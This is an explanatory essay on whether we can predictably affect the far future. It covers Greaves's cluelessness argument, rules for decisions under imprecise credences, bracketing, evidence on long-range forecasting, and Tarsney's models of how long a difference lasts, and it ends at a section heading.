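# Can we predictably affect the far future? Cluelessness, Tarsney's models and Thorstad on the time of perils

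## Longtermism and the difficulty of predicting the far future

Longtermism is the view that, in most of our most important choices, what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Nick Bostrom, Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord and other philosophers have developed the case for it since the early 2000s, often with the aim of preventing human extinction. The obvious worry is that nobody can foresee such remote effects. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad have each turned part of that worry into a precise argument, and none of their arguments depends on future people mattering less than present ones.

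### What longtermists claim

Greaves also co-wrote the standard defence, *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2019). It argues that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best *ex ante* (judged on what we can expect beforehand) is one whose effects on the very long run are best. As Elliott Thornley's summary explains, the paper pairs this thesis about value with a second thesis about what we should do. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adopts the second thesis almost unchanged, and it is the definition given above. He counts anything more than 1,000 years away as the far future and leaves "most" and "mainly" vague.

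The dispute is about the stronger claim, but weaker views are also called longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford volume by both supporters and critics, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Someone can accept that and still think that most important choices should be decided by their effects over the next few decades.

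The case for longtermism starts from how long the future could be. Greaves and MacAskill point out that we have 5,000 years of recorded history behind us and ask how many years are still to come. Tarsney's cautious figure is 500 million, the time before the Sun makes Earth too hot for complex life. That is 100,000 times the length of recorded history, and it leaves out any settlement of other star systems. He offers it as an estimate of how long our civilisation could last, not as a prediction.

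But a vast future gives us no reason to act unless we can do something about it, and whether we ought to try depends on what "ought" means. Tarsney uses the word relative to evidence, so what a person ought to do depends on the probabilities that her evidence supports, given her actual powers of reasoning. It does not depend on how things turn out, which she may be unable to know, or on what she believes, which may be irrational. If something you do today will save a civilisation in the year 12,000 through a chain of accidents nobody could trace, that does not mean you ought to do it in this sense.

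Expected value is the usual way to combine probabilities with stakes. To calculate it, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a health programme will save 100 lives for certain, while a research programme has a 1% chance of saving 50,000 lives and otherwise does nothing. The research has an expected value of 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 lives, five times that of the health programme. Now suppose the research also has a 1% chance of causing 50,000 deaths. Its expected value falls to zero, and stays there if we replace 50,000 with 50 billion on both sides. So a larger future raises the expected value of an action only if the action's expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

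### Existential risk and the arithmetic of survival

Most longtermists think we can predictably affect the far future by reducing existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Longtermism*, an introduction by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, treats urgent work on extinction risks as the view's main practical upshot, and lists pandemics, an AI disaster, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Extinction appeals to longtermists as a focus because it is permanent. The case for preventing it requires only that future people's existing is better, in expectation, than their not existing, and that we can make a catastrophe less likely, so we need not predict what people in the year 5000 will want or how they will govern themselves.

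The benefit also grows with the length of the future. Ord (2025), in a thread of chapter summaries for the Oxford volume, contrasts this with "pure advancements", which bring forward progress that would have come anyway. Their value does not grow with how long humanity lasts, so they are unlikely to do as much good. This has left the argument narrow. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe that the standard case concerns a small set of risks and choice situations.

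How much we gain by avoiding a catastrophe depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. Let r be the probability of an existential catastrophe in any one century, and suppose that r never changes. Humanity gets through the next century with probability 1 − r, through the next two with probability (1 − r)², and through the next n with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Each century that humanity completes adds one to the total, so the expected number of further centuries is the sum of these probabilities, a geometric series:

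(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century this comes to 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. At 0.1% it comes to 0.999/0.001 = 999.

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 20% | 4 | 10.7% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.0% | 90.5% |

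The top row represents a view that people seriously hold. In 2003, Martin Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, the most pessimistic academic estimate of near-term risk that Tarsney knew of.

It is often easier to let time run continuously. Then r is a rate per year, and the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−rt). Rees's 50% a century corresponds to a rate of about 0.69% a year, and 20% a century to about 0.22%. If each year of survival has value v, the expected value of the whole future is the integral of v·e^(−rt) over all future time, which equals v/r. (At 20% a century this gives about 448 years' worth of value. The sum above gave 400 because it counts only completed centuries.)

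Discounting future benefits at the rate r gives exactly the same integral. A constant risk therefore works like a discount rate, even for someone who cares equally about every generation, because a benefit due in 1,000 years is worth nothing if nobody is there to receive it. At a risk of 20% a century, a benefit due in 10,000 years gets a weight of about two ten-billionths. If the risk fell sharply after a few centuries instead of staying constant, the later weights would be far larger.

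Intuition is a poor guide to cumulative probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Someone who adds the yearly figures gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. People underestimate the cumulative chance more often than they overestimate it.

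### How far ahead people can forecast

Philosophers doubted that we could predict remote effects long before anyone measured forecasting skill. In a 1903 passage that Tarsney quotes, G. E. Moore wrote that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would base a choice on a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries. Tarsney adds more recent reasons for pessimism. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. In complex systems, tiny differences in starting conditions can also grow into huge ones.

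The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose Expert Political Judgment project collected experts' probability forecasts on topics such as elections, economic growth and defence spending in about 60 countries. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, he wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". His data do not show that it had fallen all the way to chance by then, although people sometimes repeat the finding that way.

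*How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a survey for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, re-examines the experts' scores. Their calibration score was .023 for questions one or two years ahead and .026 for longer questions, mostly three to five years. The score reflects squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so both figures mean a typical gap of about 15 or 16 percentage points. Their score for discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, fell from .027 to .021. This means they captured roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes on the shorter questions and 13% on the longer ones, where a forecaster with no such ability would capture none. The decline is small, and the experts remained well above chance. Non-experts were even slightly better calibrated on the longer questions.

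Muehlhauser was mainly interested in long-range forecasts, which he defines as those of ten years or more, but he found that he could learn very little about them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and many of their statements were too vague to check. One forecaster in 1964, for example, expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear what would have counted as reliable. Scoring was also a problem. In a follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned, the evaluators wrongly marked a 1975 forecast about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 as 13 years out, because the antennas it described already existed in 1972. He was also unconvinced by the random-guess benchmark used by Fye and colleagues (2013), who had concluded that long-term forecasts succeed less often than random guesses. Tarsney cites that conclusion as one of his grounds for pessimism,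 but it deserves less weight than the others.

A better test became possible in 2022, when the last of a set of 25-year forecasts from Tetlock's old project came due. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues picked these topics because they change slowly. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

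They scored each answer with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. A harder standard to beat is a forecaster who knows in advance how often such events will happen overall and gives that figure every time. That forecaster would have scored about 0.078 on the nuclear questions, where specialists in proliferation averaged 0.034 and the other participants 0.057. On the border questions, the same forecaster would have scored 0.128, and the specialists' 0.097 was no better than the others' 0.092. Errors also grew with the forecast horizon two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

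So some people could predict some things about world politics 25 years ahead, at least on a topic chosen to give them a fair chance. The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. The samples were small, the participants were hurried, and the scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. All the positive outcomes on the nuclear questions came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The paper also calculates that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, but that a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it. That last result should trouble longtermists in particular, because the events they most want to foresee are rare catastrophes, and success over a period without one is weak evidence of skill at foreseeing one. In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 100 years,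 but those answers can't be fully scored until 2097.

Statistical models can forecast about as far ahead. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six models on 136 long annual series, covering ten economic variables in up to 18 countries each. They found that well-calibrated forecasts were possible up to 25 years ahead but not 50. A well-calibrated range contains the truth as often as it should, but it can still be too wide to guide a decision.

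There is almost no evidence beyond that. Tarsney knew of no dataset of forecasts with horizons longer than a century, and he counts the far future as starting a thousand years from now. Reaching it would mean extrapolating the existing results forty-fold, and nobody knows whether accuracy keeps falling at the same rate, levels off, or collapses.

These tests also fall short of what longtermists need because most forecasting research concerns "state" forecasts, of what the world will be like, while anyone who wants to improve the world needs "impact" forecasts, of the difference an action would make. David Rhys Bernard, who wrote the Oxford volume's chapter on forecasting the far future with Eva Vivalt, drew this distinction in an earlier funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. Skill at one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee skill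 at the other. A doctor may know that a vaccine will cut deaths without knowing how many people will fall ill, and a demographer may predict a country's population well without knowing how to change it.

Impact forecasts have had some success over short periods. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts of research results, found that people overestimated treatment effects, although the average forecast was a good guide to the actual effect. Bernard tested forecasts of the long-run effects of randomised trials, where "long-run" still means only years or decades. He reported to the funding platform Manifund that experienced forecasters did better than academics, by a margin that depended on the measure of accuracy.

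Even a rough impact forecast has some use if we discount it for its roughness. *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, from Rethink Priorities, describes a model in which we receive an unbiased estimate of an action's value at each future date, with noise that increases the further off the date is. If the noise grows fast enough, the long-term effects can have the smaller expected value, however large the raw estimates. The textbook formula for combining an estimate with a prior belief shows why. Suppose that before seeing any estimate we expect an effect of zero, with a variance of 1. We should then divide any estimate by 1 plus the variance of its noise. A near-term estimate of 1 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks to 0.5, while a far-future estimate of 100 with a noise variance of 10,000 shrinks to about 0.01, one-fiftieth of the near-term value.

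How much the far future should count in our decisions depends on what kind of ignorance we have and how long we can expect the future to be. Greaves argues that for many choices we have reasons on both sides about the remote effects and no clear way to weigh them, so we cannot tell which act is better even in expectation. Tarsney assumes that we can tell, and asks how long the difference we make would last before some later event undid it or made it irrelevant. Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should expect a short future, and so should place less value on reducing that risk, unless they can show that the danger will soon pass.

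## Greaves on cluelessness, and the replies

We could ignore the remote effects of our actions if they faded fast enough, and some earlier philosophers thought they did. In 1903 Moore suggested that after enough time an action leaves only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", which are unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in its immediate effects. J. J. C. Smart, defending utilitarianism in 1973, compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone thrown into a pond.

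Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answers them with the example of an everyday good deed. Suppose she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds, and those people affect others in turn. Some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so they have a different child. Everything that child does is among the effects of helping the old lady, and the number of people whose identity depends on the choice to help grows with each generation.

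The good and bad remote effects cancel out to some extent, but not enough for us to ignore them. Suppose each remote effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the rest. The typical size of the total after n effects is about 0.8 × √n, so it keeps growing and reaches about 80 units after 10,000 effects. If helping the old lady is worth one unit in itself, the chance that helping turns out better overall is then 50.4%. Greaves concludes that we are never justified in being much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than another.

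Greaves thinks this is harmless, because we can choose by expected value. In the same model the remote effects are as likely to be good as bad, so their expected total is zero and helping the old lady is still worth one unit in expectation. We can tell a story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and an exactly parallel story in which leaving her at the kerb does. If the two stories are equally probable, they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Cases with this symmetry are called simple cluelessness.

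### The Principle of Indifference

James Lenman, who pressed the worry in his 2000 article *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, rejects the step to equal probabilities. Our only ground for it is that we have no more evidence for one story than for the other. That supports equal probabilities only if we assume the Principle of Indifference, the rule that a rational person gives equal credence to rival possibilities when her evidence favours none of them.

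In its general form, the principle of indifference contradicts itself, because the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from her shelf and that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. If they are the ten colours you can think of, it gives red 1/10. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, and it is worse for continuous quantities. Suppose you know only that a 100 km drive took between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over times, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But the average speed must have been between 50 and 100 km/h, and if you spread your credence evenly over speeds, the chance is 2/3.

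Many philosophers have responded by giving up the principle. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because we can't do without something like it. We use it when we assign a 1/2 chance of heads to a coin we know nothing about, and statisticians use it when they analyse a medical trial starting from a "flat" prior. The paradoxes show only that the true principle must be narrower than the general one. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state it, but she thinks we can recognise clear cases. The two dictator stories are one such case, because each mirrors the other.

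So Greaves's defence rests on an intuition about symmetry rather than a worked-out principle. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, the problem Greaves finds in choosing between charities also arises in deciding whether to help an old lady across the road.

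### Bednets and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls our cluelessness about two acts, A and B, complex when three conditions hold:

1. We have some reasons to expect A's unforeseeable effects to be systematically and substantially better than B's.
2. We have some reasons to expect the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rated it highly mainly because nets prevent the deaths of children under five. But saving a child's life also changes the size of the population. The child lives for perhaps another 60 years and may have children of her own, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. In *Maximal cluelessness* (a 2019 working paper, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021), Mogensen found that studies disagree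 about whether the fall in births fully offsets the deaths averted. Even if we knew, we would still have to decide whether a larger population is good. It puts more strain on the environment but also contains more people who might invent things. There may be political harms too. Emily Clough has argued that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less care themselves and citizens may stop demanding it from them.

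The case that the world has too many people draws on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so we can't appeal to symmetry to assign each of them 50%. We also can't dismiss the question as minor, because the effects on everybody else may add up to far more than the benefit to the child.

### Two probability functions and three rules

Greaves suggests that in such cases a rational person may have imprecise credences, so that a set of probability functions represents her beliefs. When the evidence does not favour one function over another, she keeps both. An act can then have a different expected value on each function, so she needs a new rule for choosing.

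Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, supply convenient numbers for a comparison that Mogensen devised, between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation and giving to Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise die, and the treat is worth 1 unit to the child who gets it. The long-term future is worth −100 if the world depletes its resources and 50 if it does not. If you pay for the treat, the probability of depletion is 30%. If you pay for nets, it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, and the two ends of that range are enough to show the problem. (No single donation could matter so much, but smaller probabilities with larger stakes would produce the same pattern.)

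| | Expected value if nets leave the risk at 30% | Expected value if nets raise the risk to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 15 | 10 + 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −60 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6 | 6 |

The two functions rank the donations differently, and Greaves considers three rules for what you may do. Under the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function. Neither donation has a higher expected value on both functions, so you may choose either. Under the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function. Each donation has a lower expected value than the other on one function, so either choice is wrong.

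The supervaluational rule takes its name from a theory of vague language. An act is determinately permissible if it does at least as well as every alternative on every function, and determinately impermissible if on each function some alternative does better. Otherwise there is no fact of the matter. Here it is indeterminate whether you may buy the nets, and equally indeterminate whether you may pay for the treat. (Greaves's manuscript has "all" where the definition of determinate permissibility needs "any". With "all", both donations would be determinately permissible, which is not the verdict she draws.)

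Greaves prefers the supervaluational rule because she wants to explain why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Some people who might otherwise give a large part of their income to charity hold back because they aren't confident enough that it will do good. The liberal rule puts them in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good bales of hay, but most of us would just pick a bale. The restrictive rule puts them in a moral dilemma, but neither option need be cruel or abhorrent, so they could again just pick one. Under the supervaluational rule, they are trying to do what is permissible, but it is indeterminate what that is.

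Cluelessness also differs from the tie that Buridan's ass faces. If two bales are equally good, one extra straw decides the matter. But adding 5 units to the value of the treat raises Make-A-Wish from 6 to 11, which is still between −60 and 15, so the choice remains unsettled.

Greaves has doubts about this, because governments deciding whether to go to war, and people deciding whether to have children or which degree to take, also have reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgment and live with some arbitrariness, and she thinks being paralysed by every such choice would be close to an illness. Either we should treat the choice of a charity the same way, or her three conditions don't capture what is troubling about it.

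### How far the argument spreads

Mogensen sets aside the question of discomfort and asks what a person who wants only to do the most good should do. He applies the maximality rule, his name for Greaves's liberal rule, and concludes that such a person need not prefer bednets to Make-A-Wish. When he wrote, a wish cost about $7,500 on average, and saving a young child's life with nets cost about $4,500. But he argues that the lives saved account for very little of the difference in expected value. Bostrom had estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. If nets have any effect on that risk, through population, growth or technology, the effect could outweigh everything the evaluators measure, and we don't know whether nets raise or lower the risk.

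Mogensen doubts that this favours projects that aim directly at the far future, because nobody can observe whether such projects achieve their ultimate aims, and the intuitive guesses we have to use instead have a poor record where people could check them. He concedes that he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must spread out so widely, and he relies on the reader's sense that they should. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them while taking both the long term and our ignorance seriously.

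Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism against the charge of cluelessness. They take no position on whether rationality permits or requires imprecise probabilities, but they don't think any plausible amount of imprecision undermines their case. They think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce the risk from AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. But the best near-term charities save about 0.025 lives per $100, according to the figures in Thornley's summary, so AI work would have to save more than that on every function in the set. Ruling out 0.001 doesn't establish this.

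More seriously, such work might do harm. Even if we are sure that extinction would be bad, we may not be sure which of our actions make it less likely. The same summary gives an estimate that $250 billion spent on preventing pandemics would cut the risk of extinction this century by 1 in 2.2 million, which comes to about 200 million extra lives for every $100. If a probability function instead has the spending raise the risk by the same amount, every $100 means about 200 million fewer lives. Kollin and colleagues think longtermists have been too quick to dismiss such functions. They draw on Simon Friederich's examples of how efforts to reduce risk could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens could help someone build a bioweapon.

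### Settling on a best guess

A defender of ordinary expected value can reject the first step of this argument. On the orthodox view, a rational person settles on a probability for each possibility, and then one donation has the higher expected value. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, develops it by treating complex cluelessness as having fragile best guesses, which further evidence could easily change. The remedy is to find out more about whatever matters most. Lewis thinks the effect of population size on technological progress is a better subject for research than the effect of nets on child deaths because it makes so much more difference to the total, though it may be harder to study.

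Precise probabilities also prevent some odd behaviour. Mogensen describes a case from Adam Elga in which someone offers you two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if your probability for the claim ranges from 30% to 70%, each bet has a positive expected value on some of those probabilities and a negative one on others, so the maximality rule lets you refuse both and give up a certain gain. Mogensen notes that we can call this irrational only if we deny that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is.

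Critics usually object that precise probabilities are arbitrary. In the donation example, buying nets is better if you think the risk of depletion with them would be below 36%, and worse if you think it would be higher. Someone who settles on 33% should buy nets and someone who settles on 40% should pay for the treat, but neither can justify their number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that sets of probability functions have the same problem, since someone must decide what goes into the set. The nets are better on every function if the range runs from 30% to 35%, but extending it to 37% adds functions on which they are worse, so there is no longer a verdict. Magnus Vinding, in his 2026 essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, similarly objects that the maximality rule lets a few outlying functions decide the result even though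 no sharp line separates plausible functions from implausible ones.

I would not expect this part of the dispute to end soon.

Carr's reply weakens the complaint about arbitrariness, but it gives no reason to pick 33% over 40%, and the choice of charity still depends on which figure is used.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

Since 2025 the debate has turned to unawareness, the fact that many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, part of a series of posts, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ordinary expected value doesn't fit this situation, because someone trying to improve the whole future can't list the outcomes the way someone betting on a die can. The outcomes she can name, such as "misaligned AIs take over", each cover many futures of very different value.

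DiGiovanni's June 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises. First, to justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the first act the higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is that coarse. The conclusion is that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring any act to any other.

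One reply is that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out in expectation, as they did with the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry. Another reply, which he attributes to Greaves and MacAskill, is that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since in both cases we lack information but can still make trade-offs. He objects that we can't make precise trade-offs between outcomes we can't specify.

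Richard Ngo has raised a version of Greaves's own doubt, which is that we are unaware of things in everyday decisions too, yet we aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we understand how things work and have succeeded in similar situations before. That distinguishes choosing a degree from trying to benefit the whole future. It works less well for going to war, which is also on Greaves's list, because governments have much less experience to go on. DiGiovanni acknowledges that disagreement over the third premise depends partly on intuitions that are hard to spell out, and that he is relatively confused about the first premise and about when we should act on a best guess.

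### Bracketing, and whether longtermism is the target

Common sense suggests leaving out the effects about which we are clueless and deciding based on the rest. Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues turn this into a theory they call bracketing. In its "bottom-up" form, you consider each beneficiary separately and drop those for whom you can't tell which act is better. In the donation example, you drop future generations. That leaves 10 units for one child against 1 for the other, so you buy the nets.

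But this can lead you to choose an act that is certain to do less good. For example, you might have to choose between two acts whose effects depend on the toss of a coin of completely unknown bias. Act A gives Ann 1 unit whatever happens, and gives 10 units to Bob on heads or to Carl on tails. Act B gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 units to Carl on heads or to Bob on tails. B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11, however the coin lands. Yet you can't tell which act is better for Bob, or for Carl, so you ignore the effects on both of them and choose A because it is better for Ann.

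The paper therefore favours a "top-down" form, in which you look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom you can tell which act is better. In the coin case that group is all three people, so you choose B. In the donation case it is the two children, so you still buy the nets. Both forms can rank act X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, so someone might be able to lead you through a series of trades that leaves you worse off. The paper proposes a rule for sequences of choices that blocks such trades. Bracketing also depends on how we divide up the beneficiaries. Since our actions change who will exist, the paper suggests that dividing them by regions of space and time may work better than dividing them by person.

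Bracketing is the only one of these proposals that favours the near term over the far future. Cluelessness alone doesn't favour the near term, because it affects bednets as much as attempts to prevent extinction. It also affects every moral theory that gives weight to all the consequences of an act. Greaves points out that most moral theories do this, not just consequentialism, although a theory with other duties can still guide us when consequences don't. DiGiovanni likewise holds that we can go on valuing honesty and compassion. Longtermists have a particular difficulty because they say far-future effects should mainly determine our choices. If we are clueless about those effects, we may have no idea what to do even if longtermism is true.

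Bracketing supports near-term interventions only if we can judge their near-term effects. But some of the disputed effects of bednets, those on births and local politics, would appear within decades.

How much cluelessness matters also depends on how large the remote effects are. If the future in the donation example were worth −1 or 0.5 instead of −100 or 50, the nets would have an expected value of 10.05 on one function and 9.3 on the other, compared with 1.05 for Make-A-Wish, so both functions would favor the nets. Tarsney tries to estimate the size of such effects using precise probabilities.

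## Tarsney's models of how long a difference lasts

Tarsney grants longtermists the precise probabilities that Greaves questions. He also supposes that an outcome is as good as the total welfare in it, and that we should maximise expected value. He calls these assumptions together "expectational utilitarianism". Someone who accepts them all can still reject longtermism on factual grounds if she doubts that anything we do now will make a difference for long enough.

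Her doubt might be about our power or about our knowledge. What Tarsney calls the control challenge is the claim that nothing we could do would improve the far future much, even if we knew the objective chance of every consequence. The epistemic challenge is the claim that some actions might improve it a great deal, but we can't tell which. Tarsney finds the control challenge hard to believe. Someone who knew all the chances could write a book of instructions for the people best placed to steer civilisation, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. If longtermism is false for the rest of us, the reason is probably our ignorance. His equations don't separate the two challenges, though, since a low expected value could come from either.

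Tarsney tests persistence, which requires that the state we bring about lasts and that the state that would otherwise have come about would have lasted too. If you persuade a country to adopt a reform that it would have adopted anyway 20 years later, you have gained 20 years, however long the reform survives. Persistence also has no value by itself. A rust-proof object buried deep underground will probably still be there in a million years, but it will benefit nobody. Tarsney concentrates on preventing extinction partly because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it late, more easily than they can undo an extinction.

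### What a million dollars buys

Tarsney imagines a philanthropic organisation with $1 million to give away. It could fund public health in poor countries. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save about 333 lives. At 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, each equal to one year in full health) per life, that is about 10,000 QALYs. The organisation could instead fund research on pandemic risks, in the hope of preventing an existential catastrophe. Tarsney counts no benefit from this research during the next 1,000 years. Its value depends on p, the amount by which the grant raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists at the end of that period.

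To estimate p, he asks what humanity could achieve if it did nothing else. Suppose that everybody worked solely on survival for the next thousand years, and that this raised the chance of surviving the millennium by one percentage point. Five billion people working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, put in 10¹³ hours a year and 10¹⁶ hours in all. A million dollars hires ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours. If every hour contributes equally,

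p = 0.01 × 20,000/10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

or one chance in 50 trillion.

Tarsney thinks this is almost certainly far too low. Humanity could probably achieve more than a one-percentage-point change if it devoted all its labour to the problem. The first hours spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later ones, and work done in 2500 cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2100. He also converts some published estimates into the same units. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 figures for biosecurity imply a p of at least 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and perhaps as much as 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate from the same year by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours implies 10⁻⁷, five million times Tarsney's own number.

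### Nullifying events and the two equations

Suppose the grant works, and humanity is alive in 1,000 years when it would otherwise have died out. The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. After either event, the grant's success no longer makes a difference in expectation.

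If these events happen at a constant rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened by time t is e^(−rt), so r works as a discount rate in the same way as a constant risk of extinction. Tarsney multiplies this chance by the value of civilisation at time t and adds up the results, starting the clock 1,000 years from now:

Cubic growth model: EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ·n(t))·e^(−rt) dt

Steady state model: EV = p × ∫ vₑ·e^(−rt) dt

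Here vₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, which he keeps at about today's level, 6 billion QALYs. In the steady state model humanity never leaves Earth, and he stops counting after 500 million years. In the cubic growth model humanity also settles other stars, beginning at the start of the period he counts and spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars settled by time t is n(t), and vₛ is the value of a year at each of them, which he puts at 300 million QALYs, as if the average star supported 300 million people with happy lives much like ours. In this model he counts for 10¹⁴ years, until the last stars burn out.

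The table gives the value of the pandemic grant as a multiple of the health grant's 10,000 QALYs.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for one | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 0.000135 | 7,400 years | 1 | 0.00009 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
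| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47.4 million | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 449 billion | 1.2 |

On Earth, the grant's value is close to p × vₑ/r, where r is the yearly rate of nullifying events, so halving r doubles the value. The pandemic grant beats the benchmark only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. Even with no nullifying events, the 500-million-year limit caps the grant's value at six times the benchmark.

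With space settlement, the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the value is proportional to the integral of t³·e^(−rt), which is 6/r⁴. Between r = 10⁻³ and r = 10⁻⁵, the value is close to (0.000135/r)⁴ times the benchmark, so halving r multiplies it by 16. This formula stops holding at lower rates because settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light reach the edge of the Milky Way after 1.3 million years, and stars beyond it are about 75,000 times sparser.

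Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 10⁻² and sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. He thinks the cubic growth model's threshold of 0.000135 is towards the high end of the plausible range, so the pandemic grant is probably, though not obviously, the better option in that model. He considers the steady state threshold extremely demanding. The chance that a new intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it.

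The pandemic grant can win even if little of its value comes from the very distant future. At r = 10⁻⁵, 99% of its value arrives within about a million years. This weakens a recent objection from Schwitzgebel, who argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nothing we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years ahead, or at least that we can't be justified in believing it will. The cubic growth model gives him some support, since even at r = 10⁻⁸ the chance that no nullifying event occurs in a billion years is only about 1 in 22,000. But ignoring all value after 100 million years would almost never change which grant wins in Tarsney's model, and Tarsney suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists about thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

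### When we are unsure of the rate

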